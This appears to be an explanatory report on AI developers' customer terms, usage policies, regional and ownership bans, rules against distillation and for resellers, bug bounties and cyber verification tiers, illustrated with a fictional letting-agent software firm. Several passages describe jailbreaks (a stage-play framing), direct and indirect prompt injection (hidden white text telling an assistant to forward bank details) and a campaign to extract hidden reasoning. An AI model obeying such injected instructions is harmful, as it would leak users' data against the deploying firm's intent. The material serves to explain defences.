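# AI companies' customer rules, usage policies and bug bounties

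## The documents that set these rules

AI developers publish rules on who may use their models, what users may do with them, and how outsiders should report flaws. The models are large language models, which are programs that answer text with text and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, each keep one set of documents for customers and another for outside researchers. The customer documents are terms of service, a usage policy (the part of the contract that lists what users may not do) and a list of supported countries. The documents for researchers are a disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw, and a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports that fit published rules.

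Brackwater is an imaginary firm in Leeds with thirty staff. It sells letting agents an assistant that reads tenants' emails and uses Claude to draft replies.

### From the developer to the end user

People use a model either through the developer's app or through its API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send text to the model and receive its answers. The contract depends on which they use. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to API customers and company plans, according to its index of legal documents. A programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can therefore fall under either contract, depending on how she pays for it.

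Brackwater needs the API, so it accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Because the firm is British, its contract is with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, and an unresolved dispute goes to an arbitrator in Dublin. The contract contains little about forbidden uses. It incorporates by reference the usage policy, the supported regions policy, and extra terms for particular products, so these bind Brackwater even if nobody there reads them. Anthropic can also change the main terms, and changes normally take effect thirty days after it posts the new version. Individuals accept the usage policy and the regions policy in the same way, through Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

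OpenAI's contracts have a similar structure. Its *Business Terms* incorporate its usage policies, and its *Service terms* (2026), which contain the rules for particular products, override the main agreement where the two conflict. A customer who has read only the main agreement may therefore misunderstand its rights and obligations.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three layers. It prohibits some uses for everyone, including weapons development, malware and fraud. It adds duties for uses that can put a person's health, money or housing at risk, and sets a few further guidelines for things like consumer chatbots. Drafting a reply about a broken boiler doesn't trigger the extra duties. If Brackwater's assistant started to rank rental applicants, a qualified person would have to review the ranking before anyone acted on it, and the letting agent would have to tell applicants that AI was involved.

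The list of supported regions sets where customers may use the service. OpenAI lists only the countries it supports for its API, so any country not on the list is unsupported. Customers who use the service in an unsupported country, or offer access to it there, risk being blocked or suspended. Anthropic also considers who owns a customer, under a rule it announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

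Anthropic addresses its usage policy to anyone who submits text to its models, including people who use another company's product built on Claude. But a clerk at a letting agency has probably never agreed to anything with Anthropic, and may not know that the product uses Claude. In practice, Anthropic relies on its contract with Brackwater, which makes the firm responsible for all activity under its account. If Brackwater's users break the usage policy and a third party makes a claim against Anthropic over it, Brackwater has to defend Anthropic and cover the award. OpenAI likewise makes its business customers responsible for people who use its models through the customer's application. It would be prudent for Brackwater to copy the developer's prohibitions into its own contract with the letting agents.

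Brackwater could also have bought Claude through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and sells other firms' models. The developer's usage policy still applies in that case. In its terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) required them to follow the policy and to make "reasonable efforts" to see that their own users did. Under those terms, Anthropic received usage figures, such as volume, but not the text of questions and answers. Under its terms for Amazon's cloud, it could also receive a notice when someone submitted harmful content. Both sets of terms may have changed since, but they show that a developer selling through a cloud provider may have to enforce its policy partly on second-hand information.

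Resellers need Anthropic's approval. Carahsoft, which sells software to American public bodies, publishes a version of Anthropic's terms that adapts some obligations to federal law but keeps the clause on the usage policy and supported regions. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree on different use restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

### How developers find and punish a breach

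Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs the monitoring. Some checks happen while the model is answering, usually through a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. If a user asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, a classifier can block the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, which uses a list of principles on what content to allow and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A block does not by itself count as a breach of the usage policy. Anthropic can also ask a business customer to prove its identity and explain how it is using the model, and the customer must cooperate with reasonable requests.

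The penalties, from mildest to most severe, are a warning, slower or limited access, suspension and a permanent ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on the level of violating traffic across the whole account. So if a clerk at one agency uses the assistant to write phishing emails, that traffic counts against Brackwater, and every other agency shares the risk of a penalty.

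For a business, suspension is a more worrying penalty than termination. Anthropic must give thirty days' notice to end the contract for a material breach, and Brackwater can keep the contract by fixing the breach in that time. To suspend access, Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that Brackwater or one of its users is breaking the rules. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for business lost during the suspension. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Belo, a company with 60 employees who used Claude, lost access on a Friday. Its chief executive, Patricio Molina, said the company received a vague message about a breach of the usage policy that didn't name the rule, and an online form for its appeal.

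The same enforcement affects far more individual users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those months and overturned 42,000 bans. A little over one in ten appeals succeeded, which is not a negligible error rate among appealed bans. That rate is much weaker evidence about the other bans, because appeals equaled only about 3.5% of bans, and someone who opened accounts in bulk to send spam has little reason to appeal. The ban total also doesn't separate misuse of the model from other grounds for a ban, such as signing up from an unsupported country.

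### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents

Some users break the rules by misusing a model that works as intended, for example to write a phishing email. Others get the model to do something that its developer, or the firm that deployed it, has tried to prevent.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers it was trained or configured to refuse. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent but write out the same steps when the user asks for them as dialogue in a stage play.

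Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not. It works because the model receives the deploying firm's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents as text, and cannot reliably tell which of them has authority. The injection is direct when the user types it, for example if a clerk tells Brackwater's assistant to ignore its instructions and print its confidential notes on a landlord. It is indirect when a third party plants the text in material the model reads. A tenant might send an email that looks to the clerk like an ordinary complaint about damp, but also contains a line in white letters on a white background telling the assistant to forward the landlord's bank details to an outside address.

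The harm the hidden line can do depends on what the assistant can do unaided. An AI agent is a system in which a model takes actions as well as writing text, such as reading an inbox, booking a plumber and sending the confirmation. While Brackwater's assistant only drafts replies, the clerk has a chance to notice a problem, but once Brackwater lets the assistant send them, the bank details can go out without anyone checking. Under Anthropic's rules, individuals are responsible for the actions they direct Claude to take, and firms for the agents they build.

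### Security issues and safety issues

Developers sort reported flaws into security issues, where someone gets data or control they should not have, and safety issues, where the system causes or contributes to harm without anyone breaking in. If a stranger can open Brackwater's invoices on the developer's website, that is a security issue. The nerve-agent play is a safety issue because the user was allowed to be logged in, and the problem was the system's answer.

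The security half is much older and has a settled vocabulary. OpenAI's (2025) policy on giving flaws a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. Such flaws could let an outsider read something, alter it or make it unavailable. The policy excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI classes as a model safety matter, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

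The distinction decides which team reads a report and often whether anyone pays for it. OpenAI's security bounty rules exclude problems with model behaviour on the grounds that they are not discrete bugs an engineer can fix directly, and often need substantial research. This reasoning has some merit. A programmer can fix a security flaw in a billing page in an afternoon, but a model that has learned to refuse a request for one stage play may still write a similar one.

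Indirect prompt injection fits neither half well. The tenant with the white text didn't steal a password or breach a server, but still got the landlord's bank details. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty, for safety and abuse, which accepts such cases along with other harmful flaws that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The teams running the two bounties can pass reports to each other. Researchers and companies still disagree about what counts as a bug in an AI system.

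### From the researcher to the developer

A disclosure policy sets out how to report a flaw and what the company will do in return, but it doesn't promise payment. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in systems that the company owns, operates or controls. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. It also offers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and test in good faith, though Anthropic decides what counts as good faith.

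A bug bounty pays researchers for their reports, so it needs more detailed rules. The scope defines which systems and kinds of flaw qualify. Severity is a grade for how much damage a flaw could do, and the reward generally rises with it. Most developers run their bounties through an outside platform. Anthropic uses HackerOne and OpenAI uses Bugcrowd. Both companies host programmes for many clients and give researchers one place to submit reports.

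Suppose a Brackwater engineer finds three flaws in a month. The first is on Anthropic's billing page, where changing one number in a request brings up another customer's invoices. This is a security issue in Anthropic's own system, so the bounty rules Anthropic published on HackerOne in May 2026 apply. She must create any accounts with a HackerOne email address and mark her requests with her HackerOne username. She may go only as far as she needs to prove the flaw, and she may not keep any of the data. Her report needs reproducible steps and a working demonstration, since Anthropic may close theoretical reports, including AI-written ones. If someone else reported the flaw first, she gets no reward. She must also keep the flaw confidential until Anthropic gives her written permission to discuss it.

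OpenAI takes bug reports through Bugcrowd, whose standard scale supplies the first severity grade for most findings. OpenAI can then change the grade, and the reward with it, based on how likely and how damaging an attack would be. If it lowers a grade, it must give the researcher a detailed explanation. Findings in the lowest grade, "informational", earn nothing. OpenAI aims to let researchers publish within 90 days of a report.

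Her second find is a jailbreak, which is out of scope for Anthropic's public bounty and for both of OpenAI's. Both companies still want to hear about it, Anthropic through a separate mailbox and OpenAI through a form. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's refusals across many different forbidden questions, but hers works on only one question. Anthropic also asks for enough detail to replicate a jailbreak, so she tried forty wordings to find one that works every time. But its usage policy forbids deliberately bypassing the model's guardrails without prior authorisation, and she made all forty attempts on Brackwater's account.

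The third flaw is the white text in the tenant's email. It works on Brackwater's own assistant, which Anthropic neither owns nor operates, so the disclosure policy does not cover it and Brackwater is responsible for the fix. If the same trick also hijacked one of OpenAI's own agents, such as its browser, at least half the time, OpenAI's safety bounty would cover it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible flaws submitted with clear suggestions for a fix.

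## Which customers are refused: location, ownership, rivals and resellers

Developers turn customers away because of where they are, who owns them, whether they train competing models, and whether they pass access on to other people. These eligibility rules decide who may be a customer, whatever the customer wants to do. If a property group in Shanghai bought 60% of Brackwater, Anthropic's rules would bar the firm from using Claude, even though its assistant would still be drafting the same replies about boilers.

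### Location

Anthropic's list of supported regions leaves out Russia, China, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria, according to *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين*, an article by the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar that relays a report by Russia's RT. People in those countries may not use Claude, even if they work for a permitted customer. For example, a Brackwater programmer who visits her family in Moscow has to stop using Claude Code until she leaves.

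The rule also bars staff of Russian companies from using Claude even when they work in a supported country, as the Russian technology site CNews reports in *Мы запрещаем вам все* (2026). For example, an engineer in Lisbon can lose access if her employer is registered in St Petersburg. However, a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local firm remains eligible, according to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*.

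Anthropic supports Ukraine except for Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. Russia occupies much of that territory, but Ukraine governs the cities of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні* reports that people in Zaporizhzhia lost access over both mobile and fixed connections, and that people in Kherson could not take out a paid subscription. Companies registered in these regions are also ineligible, even if their staff work elsewhere in Ukraine or abroad. Zoom and the games publisher Electronic Arts had earlier imposed similar restrictions there. Administrative borders are much easier to program than a moving front line, but using them means that a shop in a Ukrainian-governed city is refused just like an office of the occupying authorities.

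Users who evade a location rule usually do so with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country so that the developer sees the server's address instead of theirs. Blocking every VPN would be a poor solution because many firms route their staff through one for security. Anthropic can also check a user's identity after access from an unsupported area, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

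It is hard to tell how well this works. CNews reports that Anthropic began blocking accounts en masse in October 2026, while The Geek says there are no grounds for talk of mass blocking. According to EconoTimes, some users reported closures after they verified themselves with a Chinese passport, while others kept their access. If Anthropic closed accounts because of the passport alone, it went further than the rule The Geek describes, which is based on where a person is and who controls her employer, not on citizenship. But the closures may have had other causes, such as earlier logins from China, and users wouldn't necessarily know the reason.

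### Ownership

A rule based only on location leaves a gap, because a Chinese company can register a subsidiary in Singapore and open an account from there. In September 2025, Anthropic prohibited use by any organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported region, regardless of where it operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The rule took effect immediately and also covered customers who used Claude through a cloud provider, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

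Anthropic expected its ban on China-controlled firms to reduce its revenue. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the expected loss at "low hundreds of millions of dollars", and The Decoder reports that an executive expected to lose business to rivals. A lawyer quoted by TRT World thought the commercial effect might be modest. These forecasts date from the announcement, so they are better evidence of what the company expected to lose than of what it lost.

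The current wording took effect on November 12, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), an organisation is ineligible if it is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there own a majority of it or control it. The 2025 announcement already excluded companies on the basis of control, with majority ownership as an example. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications. Al-Manar, reporting at third hand, traces the ownership and control clauses to a version from May 2026. The 2025 example mentioned only companies as owners, but the new text also names people, so a Singapore firm wholly owned by one person living in Shanghai is now clearly ineligible. CNews links the clarification to Anthropic's preparations to go public, for which it would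 want to keep ineligible customers out of its reported revenue.

The word "indirectly" hides a problem of arithmetic. Suppose a parent company in an unsupported region owns 60% of a holding company in Luxembourg, and the holding company owns 70% of a software firm in Singapore. One way to measure the parent's stake is to multiply along the chain:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

The parent has a claim on 42% of the software firm's profits. By this measure, less than half of the firm belongs to the unsupported region, so the firm passes the 50% test.

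The other way is to check for a majority at each link in the ownership chain. The parent's 60% lets it appoint the holding company's directors. Those directors vote 70% of the shares in the Singapore firm, so they can appoint its directors. The parent therefore decides who runs the firm, even though it gets a minority of the profit. Anthropic's 2025 announcement doesn't specify a method, but this firm would be refused either way because the parent controls it.

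A rule that only multiplied the ownership stakes along a chain of companies would be easy to evade. If a parent owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of the next, and so on for five links, the parent's share of the last company's profits is about 3.5%, but it still controls that company.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, applies the 50 percent rule. A firm counts as sanctioned if sanctioned persons together own 50% or more of it, either directly or through entities in which they own 50% or more. The rule differs from Anthropic's in three important ways. It starts from a list of named persons, while Anthropic's starts from a list of places. It covers a stake of exactly 50%, while Anthropic's requires more than 50%. And it depends only on ownership, so a firm isn't sanctioned merely because a sanctioned person controls it through special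 voting shares.

The table applies both rules to a Singapore firm. The last column assumes that the owners are on the sanctions list.

| Owners in the unsupported region | Their combined share | Does one of them control the firm? | Anthropic's rule | US sanctions rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent with 60% of a holding company that has 70% of the firm | 42% | Yes | Ineligible, through control | Sanctioned |
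| The same parent, with another 10% of its own | 52% | Yes | Ineligible | Sanctioned |
| Three unrelated investors with 20% each | 60% | No | Ineligible if Anthropic adds the stakes together | Sanctioned |
| Founder with 30% of the shares and 60% of the votes | 30% | Yes | Ineligible, through control | Not sanctioned |
| Parent with exactly 50% | 50% | Perhaps | Ineligible only if the parent has control | Sanctioned |

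The US Commerce Department's affiliates rule for exports is a closer equivalent. The department's Entity List names foreign companies to which American firms may not ship controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. In September 2025 the affiliates rule extended those limits to any firm owned 50% or more by listed companies. The department suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026, as part of a trade truce with China. Unless the department has prolonged the suspension, the rule came back into force two days before Anthropic's new wording.

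Anthropic's rule also covers its customers' customers, because its usage policy forbids anyone to give others, including end users, access in breach of the regional rules. Brackwater therefore has to consider who owns the letting agents it sells to. A search of the British company register will probably show who owns a family firm in Harrogate within minutes. If the customer is a national chain that belongs to an investment fund with confidential investors, Brackwater may have no way to find out, and the best it can do is ask for a written assurance.

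### The case for an ownership rule

Anthropic's 2025 argument starts from the premise that companies controlled from authoritarian states can be ordered to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and find it hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. One objection is that democracies compel companies too. An American court, for example, can order a cloud provider to hand over a customer's files. But a company in a democracy can fight the order before an independent judge and sometimes win. The premise therefore depends more on the quality of a country's courts than on whether the state can compel companies.

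The rule also covers cases that this premise does not. Anthropic cites legal, regulatory and security risks as reasons for leaving regions off its list, so a country could be missing because of its data protection law. A firm with owners there would be ineligible even if no authoritarian government had power over it.

Anthropic also said that companies from restricted regions kept using its services through subsidiaries elsewhere, though it gave no figures. The stronger objection is to refusing these subsidiaries. A subsidiary with a contract is the easiest kind of user to watch, since the developer knows its name, its bank and how much it uses, and some refused companies will come back under false names. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026), Anthropic told Congress it believed that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, had created around 25,000 fake accounts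 and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba has its headquarters in China, so the location rule already excluded it. If Anthropic is right, exclusion made access harder without preventing it. That may still be worth something, because running 25,000 fake accounts takes effort and Anthropic can close the ones it finds.

The argument also depends on access causing harm. Anthropic named three kinds of harm: applications that end up serving hostile armies and intelligence services, faster AI development through distillation, and stronger competition for technology companies in the United States and allied countries. The third is commercial and geopolitical, so a reader who cares only about safety can leave it out. On the other two, critics can reply that Chinese groups have capable models of their own, and that if one American developer refuses them, another may not.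 A refusal by Anthropic alone would then mostly change who gets the money. Anthropic responds by asking the US government for export controls that would bind its competitors too. That request is consistent with its position, and it also suits Anthropic commercially because the company has already given up the sales.

The argument is strong for the most capable models and for owners that a hostile government can give orders to. It is much weaker for a Singapore shipping agent that has a Chinese majority shareholder and wants help with its invoices. Anthropic could look at each customer's use instead, but it would have to trust what the customer told it, and ownership is usually easier to check.

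### The Singapore subsidiaries

OpenAI and Google set different limits. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that both companies supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI and Google both confirmed the sales, according to The Next Web.

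The sales were lawful. US rules restricted access from China but did not broadly cover the overseas subsidiaries of listed firms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026). US rules already blocked access to a few of the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. For other models, a Singapore subsidiary could sign a contract even though its parent in Hangzhou or Shenzhen could not.

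OpenAI told the newspaper that it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it added. This doesn't quite answer Anthropic's position, because Anthropic's rule is based on who controls a company, which the nationality of its staff or founders doesn't settle. Google said its AI tools are available in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong, under policies that forbid distillation. It conceded that geographic limits do little to stop a determined user.

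Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the 1260H list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious". A listing is an accusation by the US government, and Alibaba's challenge was still open when the story appeared.

Anthropic bars all three groups and their foreign subsidiaries, but admits the ban is difficult to enforce. The company had begun closing ways around the ban only the week before, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026).

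In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and it reported the activity to the US government. The case supports both sides. For OpenAI, it shows that monitoring customers works. A defender of Anthropic's rule would call it an example of the harm the rule exists to prevent, which OpenAI noticed only after the copying had begun. Deciding between these views requires knowing how much the users extracted before the suspension. OpenAI also disclosed the suspension only after the *Financial Times* contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's monitoring, so its policy would be more convincing if it published such cases unprompted.

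Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the government should keep Chinese firms from using the most advanced models, wherever those firms log in. A government rule would prevent one developer from selling to firms that another refuses. It would also take the decision away from the companies, which could no longer make an exception for a subsidiary they judged harmless.

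### Rivals

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. A company might ask someone else's model a million programming questions, then train its own model to write similar answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The technique is common and often harmless, but developers object when a customer uses it on their models without permission.

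Anthropic's usage policy bans using its outputs to train any AI model without its prior authorisation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from November 20, 2026, ban this only for models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". Suppose Brackwater has a large model label 20,000 old emails as repairs, rent or complaints, then trains a small model on the labels. If Claude produced the labels, Brackwater needs Anthropic's permission. If an OpenAI model produced them, the answer depends on what counts as a substitute. An email sorter doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but it could count as a substitute if Brackwater built it to stop paying OpenAI for sorting. OpenAI's policy preserves any exception in the customer's own agreement, so Brackwater should check that agreement first.

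OpenAI's new text covers much more than copied answers. A customer who is building a rival model may not use OpenAI's models to write training tasks or scoring guides, to build the simulated environments in which a model practises, or to rank, correct or filter training data. The ban also applies to someone who does this work for another party and never trains a model. Research, software development and benchmarking remain allowed within these limits. For example, a rival laboratory may use an OpenAI model to mark its own model's answers for a published comparison. If it later uses the same marks in training, it breaks the policy, and OpenAI could hardly detect this from the requests alone.

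Bans on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, originally had a commercial purpose. In its 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic prohibited access "to build a competing product or service", and gave training competing models as one example. OpenAI now justifies its ban mainly on safety grounds. A model trained on another's outputs can learn its abilities without its refusals, so someone could distil a model's skill at finding software flaws and use the copy for attacks that the original would have refused to help with. OpenAI notes that even training on ordinary coding help may give the copy skills that are useful to an attacker.

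This danger is plausible, but the rule doesn't match it very well. The rule applies to models that compete with OpenAI, whether or not they are dangerous. A careful competitor that would add safeguards as good as OpenAI's still needs an exception. The safety argument alone would support a narrower ban on training highly capable models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it cannot inspect other companies' safeguards and has to base the rule on something it can observe. That reply is partly persuasive, but a ban on competing models also protects OpenAI's sales.

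If the companies' own figures are right, the attempts to copy their models are real. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes but the user doesn't see. These steps are valuable for training because they contain information that the final answer leaves out. One of the attackers' methods was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask the model to decipher it in another. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or enter its databases. The activity began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, when OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 accounts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). A later investigation found a related group of more than 15,000 users, whose activity OpenAI says it had fully stopped by July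 28.

That works out at no more than four requests per account over the two days. A usage limit on each account would never have caught it, so OpenAI had to look for a pattern across accounts. The Alibaba accounts that Anthropic described to Congress averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, which is more conspicuous, but a busy programmer might have that many in a few months.

OpenAI suspended or restricted accounts, tightened sign-up, and closed the route by which one user could replay another's encrypted reasoning. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attacks of this type succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra before the new defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has them. No one outside OpenAI has confirmed these figures, and they cover only hidden reasoning. A customer can still distil from the answers that OpenAI shows to every user, and the main defences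 against that are the contract and the monitoring that supports it.

A developer can also refuse a customer because a rival has bought it. In August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed November 12 as the date. Cursor makes a code editor that lets programmers use models from several developers. SpaceX develops Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models. As under Anthropic's ownership rule, a change of owner made the customer ineligible, but here the new owner is an American competitor and no foreign government is involved. A firm like Brackwater, whose product depends on one developer's model, can lose access to it if the firm is sold, even if its users have broken no rule.

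### Resellers

A model router passes its users' requests to models from several developers, often choosing the cheapest one that can do the job. An AI gateway does much the same. Under the policy OpenAI published on October 21, 2026, anyone whose service gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models must first get the company's review and approval. The requirement takes effect on November 20.

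An approved router handles some of the enforcement of OpenAI's rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that the router must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address concerns, and align enforcement across its own services. The policy exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features, but the rest of the usage policy still applies to them.

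If Brackwater's assistant ran on an OpenAI model, it would fall within the exemption because it reads tenants' emails and drafts replies. If the firm then gave letting agents a blank chat box with a menu of models, where they could ask anything, they would have something close to direct access, and Brackwater would be wise to ask OpenAI before launching it. A large company that runs a gateway only for its own employees is probably outside the rule, since its staff are not obviously third parties. The published text doesn't settle the case of the chat box or the employee gateway.

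Anthropic's usage policy forbids anyone to resell, proxy or otherwise provide access to Claude through unauthorised means. It specifically names services that send requests through consumer subscriptions and services that misrepresent which program is making the request. A trader who buys twenty personal subscriptions and rents them out by the hour breaks this rule even if his users make only harmless requests, such as asking for recipes.

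OpenAI has a safety reason for requiring routers to get approval. A router may send thousands of people's requests through one account, so OpenAI sees only the router. A banned user can return through it under a new name, someone in an unsupported region can gain access, and a laboratory can collect answers for distillation. If the router doesn't check its users, OpenAI's own checks lose much of their value. OpenAI says it aims to keep safeguards consistent across services. The timing is also consistent with a safety motive, since the rule appeared three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July extraction campaign, in the same update as the new limits on training rival models.

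OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want this power. Routers let customers easily switch between developers and compare their prices request by request, which benefits customers and puts price pressure on the company with the most expensive model. An approval requirement gives OpenAI influence over businesses that can steer customers to its competitors. The policy sets no deadline for a decision and includes no published test that a refused router could use to show it qualifies.

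According to the policy's changelog, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications in October 2022. Two weeks later it also stopped requiring them to register their applications, and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. The new rule brings back approval for one class of business, which is reasonable because monitoring works badly when an intermediary hides the user. But that reason justifies little more than checking whether a router can identify its users and act on abuse. The safety explanation would look sound if OpenAI approved routers that pass such checks, whatever else they sell. If it rejected well-run routers that promote cheaper rivals, it would be hard to avoid the conclusion that its reasons were commercial.

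## Access for approved customers only

Under approved-customer access, a developer releases a model or feature only to customers whom it, or a government, has checked and accepted. Unlike an exclusion list, which admits everyone not on it, this keeps out even a firm that has broken no rule until someone approves it. Brackwater can open an ordinary Claude account because it is based in Leeds, which is in a supported region, and isn't controlled from an unsupported one. If it wanted Claude to write working attacks on its own servers, it would have to apply and wait for an answer. OpenAI warns customers that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to its restricted cybersecurity features.

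Both companies require approval mainly for models that are very good at finding flaws in software. A security engineer and a thief may send the same request for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. The company can't tell them apart from the request, so it checks who is asking.

### How a customer gets in

Anthropic publishes detailed rules for access limited to approved customers. In early December 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers. In the table, "penetration test" means an authorised attempt to break into a system.

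| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
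| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants first prove who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant also describes the security work they want to do. For the upper two tiers, an organisation must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and uses phishing-resistant logins. The developer has to care about an approved customer's security because anyone who steals that customer's login gets the same access.

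Approval covers only the stated purpose. By default, that means work on the applicant's own code and systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs a second approval. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. No tier permits extortion or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working.

Approved customers get a version of the model with looser safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public and reserves Mythos 5.2 for vetted customers. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. Anthropic also has them block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

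On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For its cybersecurity tests, it reports only Mythos's scores, so outsiders can't tell from these results how much the safeguards reduce Fable's hacking ability.

Anthropic also watches approved customers more closely. By default it keeps their prompts and answers for 30 days, and people review what the automated checks flag. Some customers with an existing exemption can avoid this. The stored text may describe unpatched flaws, so it would be worth stealing. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

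Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. An API customer that exceeds its tier's limit on users also loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. A refused applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and can apply again after seven days.

### The criteria applied to a small firm

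Suppose Brackwater wants a penetration test of its assistant before letting it send emails unaided. To run the test in-house, Brackwater would need proof of a security programme, such as a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It would also need a named testing team with certified members, public work or a redacted test report. Brackwater has thirty staff and no testing team, so it hires a five-person firm in Sheffield. Anthropic's rules require the firm to apply in its own name.

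The Sheffield firm could qualify with one strong credential, such as a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of flaws. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent redacted report, work order or client reference. It then needs separate approval to sell the work as a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and Brackwater receives only finished reports. Meeting all these requirements does not entitle a firm to approval.

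The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons why Anthropic might refuse an organisation, such as a main business outside defensive work or an identity that Anthropic couldn't confirm. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel the organisation to share its access, the same concern that led to Anthropic's ownership rule. It takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic weighs these factors rather than applying them as fixed rules, so an applicant can't be sure of the result in advance.

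Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, which lets them use Claude to check whether a flaw is real. Developing exploits requires the Red Team tier, which admits only organisations. This is awkward for researchers whose bug bounty reports must include a working demonstration.

### How Anthropic widened access to Mythos

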